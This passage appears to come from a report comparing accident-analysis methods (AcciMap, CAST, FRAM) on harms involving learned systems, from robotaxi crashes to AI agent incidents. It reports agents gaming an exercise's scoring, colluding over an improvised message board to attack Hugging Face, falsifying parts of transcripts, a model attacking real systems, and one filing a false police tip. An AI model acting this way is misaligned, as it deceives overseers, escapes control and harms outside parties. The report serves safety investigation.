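After the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automated check that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. That check would probably not have stopped the tip, because the test was supposed to use the internet and the model did not break out of the test environment.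 Catching it would have required checking what the model was sending and to whom.

A CAST analyst would examine responsibility for the nine-day reporting delay by asking who had the authority to warn the police and whether any rule set a deadline for doing so. Under the legal definitions above, the tip would probably not have triggered a reporting deadline, since nobody was hurt. Anthropic also had to notify other agencies and brief the White House, which may explain part of the delay.

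### Links between agents

The Philadelphia tip involved one model, but earlier that month hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing had worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

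OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant each to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some exercises impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents came across traces of others in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

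The agents also divided up the work. Some passed on parts of their assignments, and one sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that could be traced back to this agent. The agents adopted signals for pausing or vetoing work. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances in the exercise but produced information the rest could use.

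A CAST analyst has to draw the control structure that actually operated, in which one agent gave instructions, others reported back, and OpenAI received no effective feedback about either. A diagram based on OpenAI's design would instead show about 1,200 separate loops with no lines between them. CAST can represent the actual structure because the instructions and reports are ordinary control actions and feedback. But the structure changed within hours as agents arrived, took on work or stopped running, so a single diagram would be accurate for only part of the incident. The hazard was foreseeable, since Mylius had listed "unauthorized communication channels" the year before, though as something one agent might create to reach the outside world.

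In a FRAM model, the message board is a set of couplings through which one agent's output became another's input or resource. These couplings were absent from the work as OpenAI imagined it. FRAM suits such links because it doesn't require a chain of command, and because the agents ran on only a few models, an analyst could describe a typical agent once instead of 1,200 times. But "functional resonance", FRAM's term for the effect of everyday variations that happen to coincide, would be a misleading name for most of what happened. The first contact may have come from ordinary activity that left visible traces, but after that, agents sent one another requests and assignments.

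An AcciMap would probably reduce the board to one box, "agents coordinate", and omit how the cooperation developed. It would better show the surrounding conditions: a test that contained impossible exercises, a shared service that did not keep its users apart, and a company that was slow to notice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

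However, the evidence for those upper levels is thin. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the days before and after the attack, and according to Fortune (2026) it shows that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The independent evidence on this incident is most detailed at the lowest levels, whereas in the Tempe case investigators learned a good deal about Uber's management and very little about why the recogniser produced its labels.

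Transcripts of AI agents' work can be hard to analyse and are sometimes inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. CAST, AcciMap, FRAM and the framework of Ezell and colleagues all assume that the logs have not been falsified.

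### Workarounds and intentions

None of the three methods requires an analyst to decide whether an AI system intends anything. The analyst represents the system as a source of events in an AcciMap, as a controller in CAST and as something that performs a function in FRAM. Ezell and colleagues likewise define "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in behaviour that imply no human-like mental state. Avoiding claims about intent is useful because investigators could stop too early at "the model wanted to cheat", just as they could at "the operator was watching television".

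The neutral description is probably enough for the false tip. The model did something that its instructions did not address and its developers did not want, and nobody noticed. Anthropic says most of the behaviours in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task as given. The tip doesn't clearly fit, because no instruction barred the model from submitting the form.

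The Hugging Face incident is harder to analyse. CAST would first look for a flaw in the agents' process model, and there was one. The agents reasoned that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not built that check, and the attack grew mainly out of attempts to learn how the scoring worked. Had the agents known there was no check, they might have cheated without attacking anybody. The mistaken belief can therefore explain why the cheating involved an attack, but not why the agents cheated, or why agents joined in after recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

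The four cases in Anthropic's assessment provide a more direct test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's process model was wrong, but a further test suggests that correcting it would not have been a sufficient remedy. When Anthropic altered a transcript to include stronger signs of a real environment, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. However, this result comes from one model, and the altered transcript may have left some doubt about whether the environment was real.

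CAST also covers the control algorithm, which turns a process model into action. In Uber's software, part of that algorithm was a one-second delay that someone had written and could delete, whereas a language model's algorithm comes from training. METR has therefore asked for investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how they arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for episodes that rewarded the behaviour. A "motive" in this sense is a prediction about what the system will do when conditions change, and an experiment can disprove it.

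Such predictions matter because the usual test for a cause can fail when an agent finds workarounds. HPOG's rule for drawing an AcciMap arrow is to check whether the later event would probably have happened without the earlier one. If an agent tries another route when it is blocked, removing the route it took may change little. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and some agents also communicated by other means. Closing one board might have delayed the attack without preventing it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers, that better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents.

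An analyst can record that the agents kept changing their methods while still seeking a passing score, without claiming to know what an agent wants. The analyst can then check what happens in reruns where testers block a route or make it clear that stopping is acceptable. The agents' written reasoning can suggest what to test, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces a model's actions, so the reruns should carry more weight.

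## Which causes in learned components each method shows or hides

Six kinds of cause recur when a learned component contributes to harm:

- the choice of training data and target
- operating conditions unlike the training data
- outputs that vary though nothing has broken
- changes to the model after release
- people's reliance on the output, and weak feedback about its errors
- commercial and regulatory pressure

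AcciMap, CAST and FRAM can represent most of these causes. They differ in which causes an analyst will find simply by following the procedure and which the analyst must already suspect. The comparison below is based on the earlier cases, not on a published study.

### Training data and target

The patient-selection algorithm is the clearest case, because its developers trained it to predict costs instead of medical need. CAST leads the analyst to that decision if the control structure includes development. The developers are then controllers, choosing the training target is one of their control actions, and the analyst has to ask what they believed and what feedback they had. If the control structure covers only the system in use, it leaves out the people who chose the target, and the analyst isn't led to ask why they chose it. The published CAST analysis of the Tempe crash lists no flaw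 in how Uber trained its recogniser.

*From Silos to Systems* describes how a control structure can help locate a cause in a learned component. Its example is a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and contributes to a wrong diagnosis. If the training data lacked something, the analyst would look for missing feedback between the data team and the model's developers. The analyst would classify a fault in the training as an inadequate control algorithm, and a doctor's misreading of the alert as a flawed process model. But the search ends at people's decisions, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns from them.

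An AcciMap can include a box reading "engineers choose cost as the target", and asking how that happened would lead the analyst up the map to whoever approved the choice. But nothing in the procedure prompts the analyst to add that box. An analyst who lists the algorithm as a piece of equipment may stop there, as happened with the automated vehicle in the Tempe map.

FRAM is the least suited of the three methods to finding this cause, because its analysts look for variation and the algorithm's bias was constant. They could rate the algorithm's scores "imprecise", but only after comparing them with patients' actual illnesses, and that comparison would already have exposed the bias.

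### Unfamiliar conditions and varying outputs

A model can work well on data like its training examples and badly on anything else. FRAM analysts compare work as people imagine it with work as they do it, so they have a reason to look for this problem. On Mill Avenue they would have seen people crossing mid-block and asked whether the developers expected it. CAST analysts reach the same question by examining what people believed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an overseer who assumes that an AI system's training data match its surroundings. The surroundings change, monitoring misses the change, and safety procedures based on the old behaviour stop working. The staff of Shell's Moerdijk plant made a similar mistake about their catalyst.

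An AcciMap records a dark road among the surroundings, but a mismatch between that road and the training data is harder to draw because neither the road nor the data looks like a fault on its own. None of the three methods would show whether there was such a mismatch in the Tempe crash, because the NTSB did not report whether Uber's data included people pushing bicycles at night.

FRAM should be the best of the three methods at showing variation in a learned component's outputs, and in the Tempe case it showed how one function's changing labels affected the next. However, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found that standard FRAM assumes technological functions vary little. They had to override this assumption when they applied the method to an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. An analyst who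 kept the assumption could treat Uber's recogniser as stable and look for variation only in the people around it.

A FRAM diagram also leaves out what happens inside each function. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) notes that a FRAM model of code review showed how activities depended on one another but not the control structure within them. For Tempe, the diagram can show that the labels changed and what followed, but not why they changed.

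In CAST, the changing labels appear as a flaw in the software's process model at the time of the crash. An analyst who asks what feedback the engineers received may then also ask how often the labels changed on ordinary drives. AcciMap is the least suited to this cause because it has no loops.

### Changes after release

None of the earlier accidents depended on an update to a learned component, so the hypothetical coding agent is the best example. Carlucci and colleagues' FRAM model has four main functions: a developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automatic checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system checks for bad behaviour. If the company replaces the agent's underlying model, the agent's output may suddenly vary in new ways while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model, even though every function still works as designed.

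FRAM can represent this well, but its procedure has no step for collecting a history of versions. CAST is better here because its fourth part covers changes over time, but its control structure is a snapshot, and an analyst may need one for each version. *From Silos to Systems* describes losses in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards, and argues that traditional STPA does not typically consider them. This is slightly unfair to Leveson's methods, since the Moerdijk analysis took a changed catalyst into account, although a plant changes its catalyst far less often than an AI company changes its models.

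An AcciMap shows an update only as a decision by managers or engineers. It has no natural place to record how the previous version behaved, which readers need to know to see why the update mattered.

### Reliance and weak feedback

CAST is strongest here because it requires the analyst to ask what each person believed about the machine and what information could have corrected that belief, as with the operator in Tempe and the doctors and administrators who used the patient-selection scores. The analyst still has to draw the right relationships. *From Silos to Systems* notes that the sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. A diagram based on the system's official role could miss that control.

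Barrett and colleagues add a form of reliance that has little to do with mistaken beliefs. People may know they should take a system offline and still refuse because revenue or an essential service depends on it. More feedback would not help. A CAST analyst could record the dependence as context but might easily overlook it while searching for missing information.

FRAM can show how an agent's explanation of its work may influence the person reviewing it. In the coding example, the human reviewer receives the explanation along with the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They inferred this from how the functions connect and did not measure it. FRAM can also hide reliance, as in the overtaking model, which had no separate function for attention. AcciMap analysts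 can add a box for excessive trust or missing feedback, but the Grayrigg study suggests that they may not think to do so.

### Commercial and regulatory pressure

AcciMap has the advantage here, because its upper levels cover governments, regulators and company managers, and an empty row is easy to notice. CAST treats regulators as controllers but has no good place for competition, which nobody controls. The 737 MAX accidents involved both. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around its new software, and that the company told regulators the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. CAST's control structure can show the weak evidence reaching the regulator more easily than the pressure that made Boeing rely on it.

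The published FRAM model of Tempe leaves out this kind of cause, but the coding example shows that a FRAM model can include it. One function in that example, setting policies and permissions, controls the other four. When managers want faster work, staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. Rasmussen described a similar pattern at Zeebrugge.

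In the table, "prompted" means that the procedure leads an analyst to the cause. "Optional" means that the method can represent the cause if the analyst thinks of it. "Poor fit" means that the notation distorts the cause or leaves it out.

| Cause | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and target | Optional: a decision by engineers | Prompted, if the control structure includes development | Poor fit: a constant bias shows no variation |
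| Conditions unlike the training data | Optional: shows the conditions more easily than the mismatch | Prompted: a mistaken assumption | Prompted: work as imagined against work as done |
| Outputs that vary though nothing is broken | Poor fit: no loops or frequencies | Optional: shows the flaw at the time, not how common it is | Prompted, if the analyst drops the assumption that machines vary little |
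| Changes after release | Optional: a decision, without the earlier behaviour | Prompted, though each diagram is a snapshot | Optional: a new pattern of variation |
| Reliance and weak feedback | Optional: often left out | Prompted: beliefs and feedback | Optional: needs functions for attention and checking |
| Commercial and regulatory pressure | Prompted: has levels for it | Prompted for regulators; poor fit for competition | Optional: reached through what controls a function |

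### Limits of a method and omissions by its users

A cause may be missing from a published diagram because of the method or because of the analyst. One test is whether another analyst has included the missing cause without changing the method. By that test, several of the gaps are analysts' omissions. The FRAM model of Tempe did not extend beyond the car, but Carlucci and colleagues included company policy as an ordinary function. The CAST analysis of Tempe did not discuss anyone's mistaken beliefs, although Rose's analysis of the 737 MAX centred on them. CAST would also have allowed Walsh and Schulker to add the algorithm's seller to their diagram. *From Silos to Systems* acknowledges that the flexibility that lets analysts include social causes also lets them leave such causes out.

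Fewer gaps come from the methods themselves. One is that AcciMap has no loops. STPA and CAST capture shared decisions and social influence poorly because they describe interactions as control and feedback, and *From Silos to Systems* lists this among the known limitations of STPA. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would break that assumption, so FRAM may be unreliable for analysing much of the Hugging Face attack.

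None of the three methods examines the inside of a trained model. Explaining why the model produced a particular output takes experiments on the model itself.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The October 2023 Cruise crash provides a check on the table, which was built without it. A driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a law firm's investigation commissioned by Cruise, and a companion article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), draws lessons from them. Neither paper uses AcciMap, CAST or FRAM.

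The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. A learned part of its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph.

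The Cruise software had tracked both her and the Nissan but had not accounted for a possible collision between them. It lost track of her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when braking immediately would have just avoided hitting her. The software commanded braking about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over with her underneath.

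The car moved because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, although a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

The following table applies the six causes to Koopman's facts. It does not come from a published analysis.

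| Cause | Evidence in the Cruise crash | Method most likely to lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and target | The data apparently lacked images of legs protruding from under the car | CAST, through the engineers' choices |
| Conditions unlike the training data | Another vehicle knocked a person into the lane, a scenario Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" | CAST or FRAM |
| Outputs that vary though nothing is broken | Intermittent recognition of the pedestrian | FRAM |
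| Changes after release | None reported | Not tested |
| Reliance and weak feedback | The car moved before remote staff could assess the scene; contractors' knowledge of the dragging was slow to reach Cruise | CAST |
| Commercial and regulatory pressure | Cruise was expanding its service without safety drivers | AcciMap |

Five of the six rows apply, but the table has no row for the rule that caused much of the harm. Cruise had written a rule that the car should pull over after a side impact, and the rule acted on the output of a perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. Uber's software had a similar rule, which erased an object's tracking history whenever the recogniser changed the object's label. A seventh row, for written rules that act on learned outputs, would cover both. CAST would prompt an analyst to look for such a rule when examining the control algorithm, and FRAM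 would do so when the analyst asks how one function responds to variation in another. With AcciMap, an analyst could include the rule as a decision by engineers, but the method wouldn't require it.

The crash also complicates the row on pressure. San Francisco's officials and residents had complained for months about robotaxis blocking the streets, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over at once for that reason. If so, the pressure came partly from people trying to protect public order and emergency services. An AcciMap would show this influence as an arrow from the complaints to the pull-over rule, which would make Koopman's guess look established. CAST is more useful here because it would describe the software as having two constraints, to keep traffic moving and to keep clear of people, and would show that nobody had ensured the second took priority after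 a collision.

A FRAM analyst would notice that pulling over is usually the right thing to do but becomes dangerous when the car hasn't detected where a person is. This suggests a narrower remedy than abolishing the manoeuvre, such as Koopman's proposal that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. The remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

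Cruise later showed state officials the video without mentioning the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. CAST can treat these omissions as feedback that a company withheld from its regulators. An AcciMap would need a second outcome to include them, as it would for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

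This is a modest test because the Cruise car resembles Uber's more than it resembles a hospital algorithm or a language model, and because Koopman had already organised the facts around safety lessons. Koopman also warns that a law firm paid by Cruise would be expected to favour the company, that parts of the firm's report are redacted, and that the report did not cover risk analysis or safety management. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether Cruise had considered the danger of a trapped pedestrian and accepted it, or had never recorded it.

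### Adapting STAMP methods to machine learning

Several researchers have tried to add prompts for questions that analysts could otherwise skip, mostly by extending STPA. A CAST analyst could borrow these extensions, although they were developed for analyzing hazards rather than accidents.

The fullest set is PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), the guidelines in *From Silos to Systems*. They change each of STPA's four steps:

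1. Losses include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creativity, and the system boundary surrounds the development process instead of the model alone.
2. A component may be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and datasets and safety filters appear in the diagram.
3. Unsafe actions include poor design choices and failures of communication, and whether an action is unsafe often depends on its social setting.
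4. The possible causes include changes in what the system can do.

These additions cover training data and later updates, the two causes an analyst is most likely to miss by drawing only the finished system. The evidence for them comes from analyses of the sepsis warning, an automatic insulin pump and image generators used for storyboards. The lead researcher carried out all three analyses and developed the guidelines from them, then refined the wording after a pilot study. This shows the steps are workable, but not that other analysts would find more hazards with PHASE than with ordinary STPA.

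Barrett and colleagues provide a table of prompts for the step in which STPA analysts look for causes. Each row links a type of unsafe control action to a flaw in the control loop and then to a characteristic of AI. For example, an overseer may fail to restrict a system because an update changed the system and the overseer's understanding of it is out of date. Other prompts cover deception, goals that differ from the intended ones, and AI that works faster than its human controllers. A CAST analyst could use the table as a checklist when asking why a process model was wrong.

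The table covers only one simple loop, in which people oversee a system containing AI, and only while that system is in operation. It leaves out design, development, the regulators above the overseers, automated AI controllers and interactions among agents. It would therefore be little help in analysing the choice of cost as a training target, Uber's software as a controller, or the agents' message board. Some entries are also too vague to guide an analysis. One gives "human error" as the relevant characteristic of AI, an explanation that STAMP was meant to move beyond. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary, and have tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats.

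*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which extends the control loops to the data-driven stages of development and models a neural network layer by layer to look for root causes. The paper compares DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. Of the three adaptations, only DeepSTPA tries to examine the inside of a trained model. An investigator would need access to the model itself to do this layer-by-layer analysis.

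### The frame around an analysis

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that a model's test scores cannot show that the system around it is safe. They therefore regard STAMP as promising, but warn that an analysis is "only valid inside the frame it draws". The analyst replaces what matters with measurable stand-ins, and the more detailed the resulting model of the system, the more easily people mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

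Walsh and Schulker's constraint for the patient-selection algorithm did not mention race, so a hospital could satisfy it fairly well on average and still treat Black patients worse.

Kroll and colleagues also ask whether STAMP needs to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of procedures, and whether safety engineering's vocabulary is too limited to describe social and ethical harms. PHASE partly answers both questions. But every adaptation adds detail inside the frame, which by their argument may also increase false confidence. Similarly, they argue that documentation can become an empty ritual when nobody has to act on it.

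The warning applies more strongly to STPA than to CAST. A company may announce that its product has been through an STPA, but it can't present a CAST analysis as a test the product passed, because CAST begins with a loss that has already happened. The risk after an accident is that managers carry out the recommendations and consider the matter closed. AcciMap and FRAM have frames too, as STAMP does, since an AcciMap depends on its list of actors and a FRAM model on its list of functions.

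*From Silos to Systems* suggests two defences against omissions. Analysts can write down the losses first, so that others can see and challenge anything missing, and analysts with different backgrounds can check one another's results. Both help only if somebody outside the original group sees the analysis. If every engineer on a Cruise team had thought it absurd that a pedestrian could be thrown from the next lane, the team would probably have agreed to leave that scenario out.

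### Using two methods together

The methods have different blind spots, which is the main argument for combining them. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and FRAM with a third method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which checks whether the written plan for a system is complete. They used STECA to examine AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents. These named a controller who could expand an AI system's use but none who could reduce it, and they assigned nobody to keep certain security policies up to date. FRAM then showed how exceptions could accumulate and the safeguards weaken together. STPA identified a shutdown order that came too late, and FRAM traced one source of delay to monitoring that ran only after the agent finished its session.

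This demonstrates well how findings can connect, but it is weaker evidence that combining the methods is worth the effort. The same small team applied all three methods to an imaginary company and based its FRAM functions on the STPA control structure, so the results were not independent. The team did not test whether spending the same time on one method would have found as much. Language models also suggested some of the candidate scenarios and patterns. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the problems occur in practice. They also left out AcciMap.

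The best method to pair with CAST depends on what remains unexplained. FRAM adds most when a component's output varied and logs of ordinary operation exist, as in Tempe. AcciMap adds most when the important influences came from outside any chain of command, such as the race to release the first automated car. Analysts who use only AcciMap and FRAM are not required to ask what people believed or what feedback they lacked.

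Analysing the Grayrigg accident with CAST took about twice as long as with AcciMap, so using both would take about three times as long as AcciMap alone. Building a FRAM model requires observing normal work, but Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on public descriptions of how companies intend to work. To check their findings, they would need figures such as the time from an alert to a response, or the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

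Finding time for even one method can be difficult. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) introduced STPA and an older method based on component failures to 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews suggested that the methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first reactions, not reports from people who had used the methods on the job.

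Two methods can also give different results without showing which is correct, as CAST and AcciMap did for the Sewol ferry accident. Some of the difference may be useful, because each method can cover causes the other misses, but some may be noise, since analysts using the same method also disagreed. It is hard to tell these apart when an investigation adds a second method but not a second analyst.

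Borrowing questions from the other methods takes less work than applying them in full. A CAST analyst can ask how often an output varies on ordinary days and what usually absorbs the variation, then build a small FRAM model only if the answers matter. For Cruise, the analyst would ask how often the software lost track of pedestrians on trips that ended safely, and how often a car pulled over before anyone had looked at what it had hit. The analyst can also take AcciMap's list of levels and check that none is empty.
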